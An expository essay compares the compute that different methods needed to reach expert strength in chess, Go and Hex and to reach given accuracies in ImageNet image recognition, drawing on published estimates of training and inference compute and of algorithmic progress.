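Chess programs continued to use both AlphaZero's approach and the older one. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-run open-source project, follows AlphaZero's design and now uses transformer networks. Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search but in 2020 adopted a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update most of the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. *How Reasoning Evolves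 from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives CCRL ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

Hippke's 32-fold gain between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 reflects years of search improvements as well as the introduction of the NNUE network, so NNUE must account for only part of it.

Hippke also tested Leela on an old processor, where it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. This is far smaller than the gap in compute between AlphaZero and Stockfish in their 2017 match. Hippke warns that neural networks adapt poorly to old processors and that some would not run on them at all.

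Leela's advantage can be much larger in particular positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break down. Stockfish still evaluated the position as an easy win after searching 11 billion positions. Its evaluation implied a winning chance above 99% for over 100 moves, but the game was a draw. A longer search could in principle have found the draw, but it would have needed far more than 11 billion positions.

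A good enough network can also play well without searching ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to predict Stockfish 16's evaluation of each legal move. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted value. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, earned a Lichess rating of 2,895 in blitz (very fast games) against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level.

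Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings against humans and against programs may not be comparable, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The program also got some help from search, since it consulted Stockfish when its top five moves all looked winning, to avoid switching between winning plans.

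The transformer plays without search but uses about as much compute per move as AlphaZero does with search. It takes a position and a candidate move as 79 tokens and must evaluate about 30 legal moves, which requires about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per move at two FLOP per parameter per token. AlphaZero has a smaller network and uses about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per move when it searches 400 positions. It scored 2,470 in the team's tournament, compared with 2,299 for the transformer.

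Training the transformer took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly half as much as AlphaZero's self-play. Stockfish first had to evaluate 15.3 billion moves, which would have taken a single processor thread 24 years but was still a small fraction of the total operations. The method depends on having a strong engine to imitate, and Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely to produce a player much better than that engine.

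### Grandmaster and world-champion strength

The table below gives the compute needed per move for grandmaster strength (a rating of 2,500) and world-champion strength (2,850). For Stockfish 8, it counts each position as 3,000 operations. The estimates are rough, and those marked "at most" come from programs that may have been much stronger than the target.

| Method | Grandmaster | World champion | Training compute |
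|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | not measured | 36 billion positions | tuning only |
| Stockfish 8 | 20,000 positions, or 6 × 10⁷ operations | 83,000 positions, or 2.5 × 10⁸ operations | tuning only |
| AlphaZero | at most 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations | at most 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations | at most 5 × 10²¹ operations |
| Leela's network without search | about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | not shown | no estimate |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP, against humans | not shown | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

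AlphaZero's limits are so high because its match against Stockfish 8 tested play far above any human's level. With 400 positions per move, it might well meet the grandmaster threshold of 2,500, but its rating of 2,470 was measured against other programs and isn't directly comparable with human ratings.

The Leela figure assumes a network of 240 million parameters that processes the board once as 64 squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network as grandmaster-level without search, but the human match it reports, five wins against a single player rated above 2,100, is weak evidence of that strength.

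Stockfish 8 needs far less compute to run than the other programs at either level. The transformer uses about 20,000 times as many operations per move to play at grandmaster level, and also needs a large training run.

### Extrapolating from search speed

Chess programmers had a rule of thumb that doubling a search program's speed added about 100 rating points, or about 250 for each extra half-move (a move by one side) of search depth. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess machine Belle, tested this by playing versions of it with different search depths against each other. He found that the gains shrank above a rating of about 2,000.

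In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 half-moves deep could compete for the world title. Belle searched about 8 deep at the time and had a rating of about 2,300. Deep Blue typically searched 12 to 16 deep when it later beat the world champion. Thompson gave this account after Deep Blue's victory and called his calculation "really fake-y", but the depth he recalled estimating was close to Deep Blue's.

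Anyone extrapolating had to allow for those shrinking gains. In Hippke's table, three doublings from 4,300 positions raise Stockfish 8's rating by 813 points, an average of 271 each. The last doubling, from 8.7 million to 17.5 million, adds only 14. Part of this flattening may come from the rating scale, because strong players draw more often and, as Silver and colleagues note, draws compress rating differences.

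A forecaster in the 1980s could therefore have estimated roughly when search would reach the world champion's level from only the trend in playing strength and the expected speed of future machines. The estimate would have held up because search remained the leading method until that level was reached. The forecaster would not have learned from it that a later program could play as well with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's search. Knowing about AlphaZero's method would not have brought the date forward, because its self-play training would have taken about 30,000 years at the benchmark speed of Deep Blue's general-purpose processors.

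## How much compute did expert Go need under each method?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. Programs using Deep Blue's kind of search never played it well, even on computers much faster than championship chess had required. In 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined a different kind of search with neural networks, became the first program to beat a professional in an even game.

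### Why chess search failed

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves for a typical chess position and about 250 for a Go position. At its most efficient, alpha-beta pruning must examine about b^(d/2) positions to look d half-moves ahead when each position has b legal moves. Deep Blue's 36 billion positions per move would allow a depth of almost 14 half-moves in chess, close to what the machine achieved, but only about 9 in Go.

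Searching nine half-moves ahead might still have been useful if programs could have scored the resulting positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate. In Go, every stone is worth the same, and a position's value depends on which groups of stones can avoid capture, which may take dozens of moves to settle. Programmers never found a fast formula for judging this.

Most early programs instead used handwritten rules to pick a few likely moves and searched only those, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. GNU Go, a late example, reached an amateur rank of 5 kyu. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks then count up. GNU Go had an Elo rating of 431 in a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran at five seconds per move. They set the scale by fixing the rating of Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, at 2,908. One amateur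 dan rank corresponds to about 230 points.

### Random playouts

A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can judge a position by playing quick random moves to the end many times and counting how often each side wins. In 2003 Bouzy and Helmstetter found that a program could use these random playouts to choose reasonable moves without any evaluation function. But programs that ran playouts only from the current position remained weak.

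Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, is the search AlphaZero later used for chess, but with random playouts in place of a network. Each simulation follows the moves with the best average results so far, with a bonus for rarely tried ones, then adds a position to the tree and plays random moves to the end of the game. The result updates the averages for the next simulation. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains that the tree therefore grows deepest along the most promising lines, unlike the uniform tree of basic chess search.

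Progress was fast at first. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) report in *MoGo* that their program's rating on a 9 × 9 Go server rose from 1,650 to 2,200 between July and November 2006. That was too short a time for faster processors to explain much of the gain.

By 2015 the best commercial program, Crazy Stone, had reached 6 dan on the full board and was rated 1,929 in Silver and colleagues' tournament. It ran on 32 processors. If each performed 3 billion operations per second, Crazy Stone used about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per move. Like the other strongest programs, it used simple patterns learned from human games to help choose moves, rather than relying on purely random playouts.

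### Networks that imitate strong players

In 2014 DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently trained deep networks to predict experts' moves, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta. A program could play the move the network rated most likely, without searching. DeepMind's network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that used Monte Carlo tree search, and Edinburgh's won 12% against the slightly weaker Fuego.

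AlphaGo's version of this network was much better. Used alone, it had a rating of 1,517 and won 55% of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations per move. The published layer sizes imply that one evaluation of the network takes about 2.8 × 10⁹ FLOP. Pachi had 16 processors and at most five seconds per move, which allowed up to 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations. At roughly equal strength, the network needed up to about 85 times fewer operations per move, but it first needed a training run, which Pachi didn't.

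### AlphaGo

AlphaGo used neural networks within a Monte Carlo tree search. Its policy network, trained first on human games, suggested which moves to explore. Its value network estimated the winner directly, and AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a playout. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as a set of playouts in which the policy network chose every move, but took 15,000 times less computation.

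On one machine with 48 processors and eight graphics processors (GPUs), AlphaGo was rated 2,890. Without its networks, the same program was rated 1,457. The version that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs and was rated 3,140.

Each AlphaGo evaluation took 3 to 5 milliseconds, so eight GPUs could perform about 10,000 in five seconds, using about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP. That is about 60 times as many operations as Crazy Stone used, but AlphaGo was 961 Elo points stronger.

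Training AlphaGo took about 29 days on 50 GPUs. It used an estimated 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on multiplying the published numbers of training positions by the compute per network evaluation and assuming 200 moves per self-play game. More than half of this compute went into imitating human moves.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the next published version, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It used a single network and no playouts, a design that AlphaZero soon applied to chess. During training, a search of 1,600 simulations chose each move. The network then learned to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger.

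In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games over three days. At 200 moves per game, 1,600 network evaluations per move and about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per evaluation, self-play took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using four TPUs while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

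A second training run of AlphaGo Zero used a network twice as deep as the first and played 29 million games over 40 days. The run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the resulting program reached an Elo rating of 5,185.

| Program | Elo | Operations per move | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 431 | at most 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Pachi | 1,298 | at most 2.4 × 10¹¹ | little or none |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone | 1,517 | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
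| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 5 × 10¹¹ | little |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2,890 | 3 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²³ |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |

AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated above Fan Hui while using about 15 times fewer operations per move than Crazy Stone. Its rating comes from games against other programs, so it might have done worse against human professionals. The network used about 900 times less inference compute than AlphaGo on one machine, but nearly 4,000 times more training compute.

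Some of the improvement came from better network design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and found that a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

### Could playouts alone have reached professional strength?

Crazy Stone was 979 Elo points below Fan Hui. How much more compute it would have needed to match him depends on how many points each doubling of compute would have added. Nobody has measured this up to professional strength, but results from other programs suggest a range.

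AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points by going from one network evaluation per move to roughly 20,000, an average of about 150 points per doubling. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos doubled the thinking time of a later version of Crazy Stone that used deep learning. It gained 147 points on a computer and 168 on a phone, though he played only 80 games on each device. The old rule of thumb in chess was 100 points per doubling.

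AlphaGo gained less from extra hardware. Its Elo rating rose from 2,890 to 3,168 when DeepMind increased the number of GPUs from 8 to 280, or about 54 points per doubling. This figure probably understates the value of compute, because a single machine held the whole search tree and the others could only support its search. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) estimates that increasing the number of GPUs 22-fold, from 8 to 176, helped AlphaGo no more than a fourfold increase in thinking time would have.

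The table below applies these rates to Crazy Stone. The last row assumes the gain starts at 100 points and shrinks by 10% with every doubling.

| Elo gain per doubling | Doublings needed | Increase in compute | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.5 | 90-fold | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 9.8 | 900-fold | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 50 | 19.6 | 800,000-fold | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100, shrinking by 10% each time | 37 | 100 billion-fold | 5 × 10²² |

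On the most favourable assumption, playouts alone would have needed about as many operations per move as AlphaGo did. At 100 points per doubling, they would have needed about 14 times as many, and AlphaGo would have saved more compute than its training used within about 2,000 games. But GPUs performed AlphaGo's operations much more cheaply. To use 900 times as much compute, Crazy Stone would have needed about 29,000 processors working for five seconds.

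Richard Segal found evidence that the gains did shrink. He played copies of Fuego against each other, giving one copy twice as much time, and each further doubling added less. Don (2011), replying on a computer Go mailing list, pointed out that Segal's figures still implied 41 ranks between Fuego with one minute per game and its eventual limit, which would put the limit far above any human player. However, matches between copies of one program can exaggerate the gains, and small changes in the assumptions have a large effect. If the gain in the last row shrank by 11% per doubling instead of 10%, Crazy Stone would gain at most about 910 points and never reach Fan Hui.

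Playouts can also be wrong in ways that more playouts don't correct. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) examined groups of stones that are safe with reasonable play but often die when both sides move at random. The Go program Fuego overestimated the chance of killing such groups. Running more playouts from the same position makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. The program finds the defence only when its search tree grows deep enough to contain it. In theory, Monte Carlo tree search converges to perfect play, but the compute needed to get there could be far beyond any real computer.

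These errors make the 90-fold estimate look too optimistic, since it comes from searches guided by good networks. A factor of about a thousand is a plausible minimum, but the evidence doesn't establish an upper limit.

Some researchers had reached a similar view before AlphaGo. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argued that playouts without additional Go knowledge would not reach professional level on large boards in the foreseeable future, because each gain in strength needed too much extra compute. Crazy Stone rose from 5 dan in 2012 to 6 dan in 2014. It was still a little over four ranks below Fan Hui, so at that pace it would have needed about nine more years to reach professional strength. Silver and colleagues report that people had thought professional strength was at least a decade away. AlphaGo achieved it about a year and a half after Crazy Stone reached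 6 dan.

### How quickly the cost of self-play fell

AlphaGo Zero's training run used far more compute than its method requires. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which also learns through self-play, starting from random play. Facebook's earlier replication of the method, ELF OpenGo, had used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the compute.

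One of KataGo's improvements is to search deeply on only a quarter of its turns during self-play and quickly on the rest. Quick searches let it play more games, which helps because each game gives the network only one result from which to learn who is winning. Learning to choose good moves requires deep searches, so KataGo learns moves only from those. It also predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end, so when it misjudges a game, it gets direct information about which area it misread.

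Wu measured the value of each technique by removing it and training for about two days.

| Technique | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|
| Mix of deep and quick searches | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration, with the forced moves removed from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
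| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, these factors give a ninefold reduction in compute. Wu thinks this is too low and attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. He also notes that several of the techniques helped more as training continued. These are small examples of scale-dependent improvement, and a two-day test underestimates them.

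The 50-fold figure also depends on ELF being a fair baseline. KataGo was only about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project. Wu also calls his measure of compute crude. His last revision of the paper appeared three years after AlphaGo Zero. A 50-fold fall over those three years would mean that the compute requirement halved about every six months, and a 10-fold fall would mean about every eleven. Both are faster than the halving every 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers.

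This saving may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions can differ between Go and chess. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as much as the original 19-day run.

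### Exchanging search for training in Hex

AlphaGo Zero's network matched a professional's rating without search because so much compute had gone into training it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. He chose Hex because the board size is easy to change. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 versions at different points in training. He then played these versions against each other and compared the best ones with the program MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

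Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. Jones fitted curves to results on small boards that also predicted results on larger ones, so he could estimate how much compute a large run would need before doing it. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

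Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move on the 9 × 9 board to study inference compute. Each position took about 4 million FLOP for one of his smaller networks, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Jones found that ten times as much training compute could cut the inference compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. Training with 100 times as much compute could therefore cut it by a factor of about 225.

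Training compute can replace search compute only until the program is down to a single network evaluation per move. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He suggests that the two are close substitutes because search only has to work for the current position, while training has to work for every position that might arise.

His result also implies a cheapest way to reach a given strength. Let T be training compute, I the inference compute per move, and n the number of moves the program will ever play. Strength stays the same as long as T^1.18 × I stays the same, because 10^1.18 is about 15. The total, T + nI, is then smallest when

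T = 1.18 × nI

A developer who wants to minimise total compute should therefore spend slightly more on training than on all later play combined. The more games a program will play, the longer it should train and the less it should search. The training requirement therefore depends on how much people will use the program, even when the method and playing strength are fixed.

Jones's exchange rate doesn't fit the two Go programs well. AlphaGo Zero used nearly 4,000 times AlphaGo's training compute, which at his rate would cut inference compute about 16,000-fold. Using AlphaGo Zero's network alone actually cut it about 900-fold. That network was different and larger, and it was using the minimum of one evaluation per move. It was also somewhat stronger than AlphaGo, whereas Jones compared programs of equal strength.

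## Did deep learning lower the compute cost of accurate image recognition?

In 2012 a deep neural network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, beating programs that relied on hand-designed features. Within a few years, nearly all the leading programs were neural networks. The contest used the same test for both kinds of program, so their compute can be compared more directly than in chess or Go.

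### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), an annual contest from 2010 to 2017 used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, as training data. Programs then had to label photographs outside the training data. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five of a program's guesses are wrong. Top-1 accuracy is the share for which its first guess is right.

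The winner's top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

### Recognition with hand-designed features

A program that Xerox's European research centre entered in 2010 is typical of the older method. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, describes its steps.

The program covers the photograph with small overlapping patches and computes a SIFT descriptor for each, a list of 128 numbers that summarises the directions of the edges in the patch. It then compresses each list to 64 numbers. The team had already fitted 256 bell-shaped clusters to a million descriptors, which gave the program a rough vocabulary of common textures. For each cluster, the program records how far the photograph's descriptors differ from the cluster in average and in spread. These differences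 form the Fisher vector. The program repeats this for eight regions of the picture, so each photograph becomes 2 × 64 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 numbers.

The last step is a linear classifier for each category, which multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results. These weights are the only part of the program learned from the labels.

Training on SIFT descriptors took 1,140 processor-hours, including 960 for the classifiers. The team reports that a tenth as many classifier updates would have worked about as well, which would have cut the total to 276 processor-hours. The program came second with an error of 33.6%.

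In 2011 Sánchez and Perronnin scaled the method up in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*. They used ten times as many patches per photograph as in their earlier experiments, doubled the length of the Xerox entry's vector to about 524,000 numbers, and averaged the results with those from a second set of vectors that described colour. This reduced the error on the 2010 test to 25.7%. Training on one server took 3.5 days for each of the two types of descriptor, a week in total. If the server had eight cores, like the one Xerox used in 2010, and each core ran at 2.53 billion cycles per second and performed at most eight operations per cycle, the week of training used at most 10¹⁷ operations.

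### AlexNet

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It is a convolutional network with eight layers. Each early layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so the network learns its own features.

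The AlexNet team got an error of 16.4% by averaging several networks trained on the contest's photographs, and reduced it to 15.3% with extra photographs. The runner-up, which combined several Fisher vector classifiers, had an error of 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest, calls 2012 a turning point but adds that Fisher vector methods continued to do well in the contest until 2014.

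A single AlexNet took five to six days to train on two consumer graphics cards. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that this used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five times the upper limit for the Fisher vector program of 2011. The real ratio was probably larger, and would be about 16 if the Fisher vector program's server ran at the usual 30% of its top speed.

Deep learning at first raised the compute that went into the best image classifier. Training time stayed about the same, at a week on a server before deep learning and six days on two graphics cards with it. Graphics cards could handle the extra compute in that time because they perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once, and a convolutional network consists mostly of such operations.

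Running the finished network probably took less compute than running the older program. Xerox's program needed 0.72 processor-seconds per test photograph, or at most 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. One pass through AlexNet takes about 0.77 × 10⁹ operations by Hernandez and Brown's count. But AlexNet's best results came from averaging predictions over ten crops of each photograph, which removes most of that saving.

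### Could Fisher vectors have reached AlexNet's accuracy?

To compare the two methods' efficiency, we need to know how much compute Fisher vectors would have needed to match AlexNet's 17.0% error on the 2010 test. Nobody ran that experiment, but published results give some idea of the returns to scale.

*Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* later reported results for vectors of two lengths. The error was 35.8% with about 4,000 numbers per photograph and 26.9% with 16 times as many. If each further 16-fold increase cut the error by the same proportion, reaching 17.0% would take vectors about 86 times as long as the longer ones, or 5.6 million numbers. That is only about five times the combined length of the vectors in the 2011 program. The compute for training a linear classifier grows roughly in proportion to the vector's length, so the whole run might have needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations,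 nearly the same as AlexNet.

The trend predicts an error of about 20% at the vector length used in 2011, but the actual error was 25.7%. If we extrapolate from that result instead, the vectors would have to be about 80 billion times longer.

| Numbers per photograph | Top-5 error | Error if the first step's trend had held |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 65,536 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 1,048,576 | 25.7% | 20.2% |

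The second extrapolation is too pessimistic. The program with the longest vectors was the oldest of the three, and by the later tests Sánchez and his co-authors had improved how they trained the classifiers, which would presumably have lowered the 25.7% somewhat. Still, given a 16-fold increase in length, better training alone probably would not restore the earlier trend.

Using more compute in other ways also improved accuracy modestly. Sánchez and Perronnin found that ten times as many training steps raised it by only one or two percentage points.

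More data mainly helped programs with long vectors. When Sánchez and Perronnin increased their training set from 45,000 to 926,000 Flickr photographs, the score of a program with about 2,000 numbers per photograph rose by 0.6 points, and the score of one with about 33,000 rose by 5.3. A team that increased vector length and data together might therefore have done better than the table suggests. Still, the neural network kept a clear lead with nearly four times the data, on a version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories and about 4.5 million training photographs. Fisher vectors reached a top-1 accuracy of 21.9% on it, and a network by AlexNet's creators reached 32.6%, although they averaged over photographs rather than categories, which raises the figure.

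The best attempt to improve the old features changed the method by adding a second layer. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed Fisher vectors for many small regions, compressed them using the labels, and then computed a second Fisher vector from the results. The extra layer cut the error from 23.6% to 20.8%, which closed about half the gap to AlexNet's 18.3% error when AlexNet saw each test photograph only once.

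| Program | Top-5 error on the 2010 test | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, 2011 | 25.7% | at most 10¹⁷ operations |
| Fisher vectors with an added layer | 20.8% | at most 7 × 10¹⁷ operations |
| AlexNet | 17.0% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Simonyan and colleagues say that their program took less compute to train than deep convolutional networks, which is plausible but not certain. Training on SIFT descriptors took a day on 200 processor cores. The limit in the table is calculated as if these cores were as fast as Xerox's and training on colour descriptors took another day. If the cores ran at 30% of their top speed, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, somewhat under half of AlexNet's.

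Their result suggests that the older program's main weakness was having only one layer that learned from labels. Longer vectors gave that layer more inputs but didn't let the program build complex features out of simple ones. In 2011, an estimate of the compute needed to reach 17% error, based on Fisher vectors alone, could have been anything from AlexNet's actual compute to an absurdly large number.

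### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

After networks first reached a given accuracy, the compute needed to match it fell quickly. Hernandez and Brown measured this by retraining later networks, mostly from public code with little tuning, until each matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute required fell by a factor of 44. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computer hardware, lowered the cost of a given amount of compute by a factor of 11.

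The last column of this table applies their ratios to AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

| Network | Year | Fewer passes through the data | Compute per pass | Total saving | Implied FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11-fold | 2.6 times as much | 4.3-fold | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2-fold | 1.35 times less | 11-fold | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8-fold | 5.5 times less | 21-fold | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
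| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5-fold | 5.5 times less | 25-fold | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22-fold | 2 times less | 44-fold | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |

Deep learning lowered the compute needed to match the accuracy of Fisher vectors, but this probably took between two and five years of further work. The 2011 Fisher vector program used at most 10¹⁷ operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ if it ran at a realistic speed. Training GoogLeNet in 2014 took close to the upper limit, and training ShuffleNet in 2017 took less than the realistic figure. Both networks were more accurate than the Fisher vector program, although the test photographs were not the same.

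Some later networks were better only because they could use more compute. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. But when Hernandez and Brown fully trained both networks, VGG-11 got 86.8% of photographs right and AlexNet got 79.0%.

The target was also easy by the end of the period. Its 79.1% accuracy allows an error rate of 20.9%, roughly nine times that of the 2017 winner. Hernandez and Brown made a rougher check at a harder level, the 92.9% accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and found that the compute needed fell tenfold in about four years. It halved every 17 months, almost the same as the 16 months for AlexNet's level.

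The 44-fold figure depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. The network had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. The figure also covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the search through candidate designs that produced EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think it may greatly understate progress over the period, because it starts with AlexNet, which they believe needed far less compute than earlier programs would have needed for the same accuracy. The results for Fisher vectors support this view but don't give a reliable estimate of how much compute AlexNet saved.

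### Compute, data and algorithms

Instead of retraining networks to a single target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the published results of many classifiers:

top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C measures effective compute and D effective data, both on logarithmic scales, and σ converts each into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies these two numbers, a shortage of data limits accuracy however much compute is available. C rises with the logarithm of training compute, D rises with the logarithm of the number of training photographs, and both rise with the calendar year to account for better algorithms.

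In the fitted formula, each year adds 0.159 to C, while multiplying compute by e, about 2.72, adds 0.154. Algorithmic progress therefore halves the compute needed every ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gives an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated algorithmic progress in language models with a similar approach.)

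The formula is not linear, so the share of an improvement attributed to each input depends on the order in which the inputs change. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all six possible orders.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a large vision transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, both convolutional | 25% | 50% | 25% |

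Better algorithms account for most of the early improvement, and more compute and data account for most of the later improvement. But the formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they cannot tell from their data whether the rate changed. This analysis too starts with AlexNet, so it provides no direct evidence about the shift from hand-designed features.

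### From convolutional networks to transformers

In 2020 researchers at Google applied the transformer to photographs. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and every layer can combine information from all of them. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring points and works the same way everywhere in the picture. Those restrictions suit photographs, so many researchers expected transformers to outperform convolutional networks only when trained on a lot of data.

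There is some evidence that transformers do badly at very small scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried replacing a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits with a miniature vision transformer that used the same compute, and found that it performed poorly. When he kept the convolutional design and added modern training techniques, he cut the error by more than half without extra compute or data.

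At large scale, transformers needed less compute than the convolutional networks of the time to reach the same accuracy. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, trained six transformers, seven convolutional networks called ResNets and five hybrids on Google's private collection of 300 million labelled photographs. The transformers matched the ResNets' average accuracy on five tests with between a quarter and half as much compute. The hybrids, which passed the picture through a convolutional network before the transformer, did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference disappeared in larger models.

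That comparison used ResNets, a design from 2015, and better convolutional designs soon removed the advantage. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the ResNet and made it at least as accurate as Swin, a popular vision transformer, at a similar size, even when both were trained on a larger part of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolutional and transformer designs and matched the 90.45% top-1 accuracy of a very large vision transformer with two-thirds of the computation.

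*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison over the widest range of compute. Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled photographs, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 TPU core-hours. The error measure they tracked during training followed a scaling law across this range. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers with comparable budgets, and the best reached 90.4%. Smith and colleagues did not train the transformers themselves, so the comparison could miss a modest difference in either direction.

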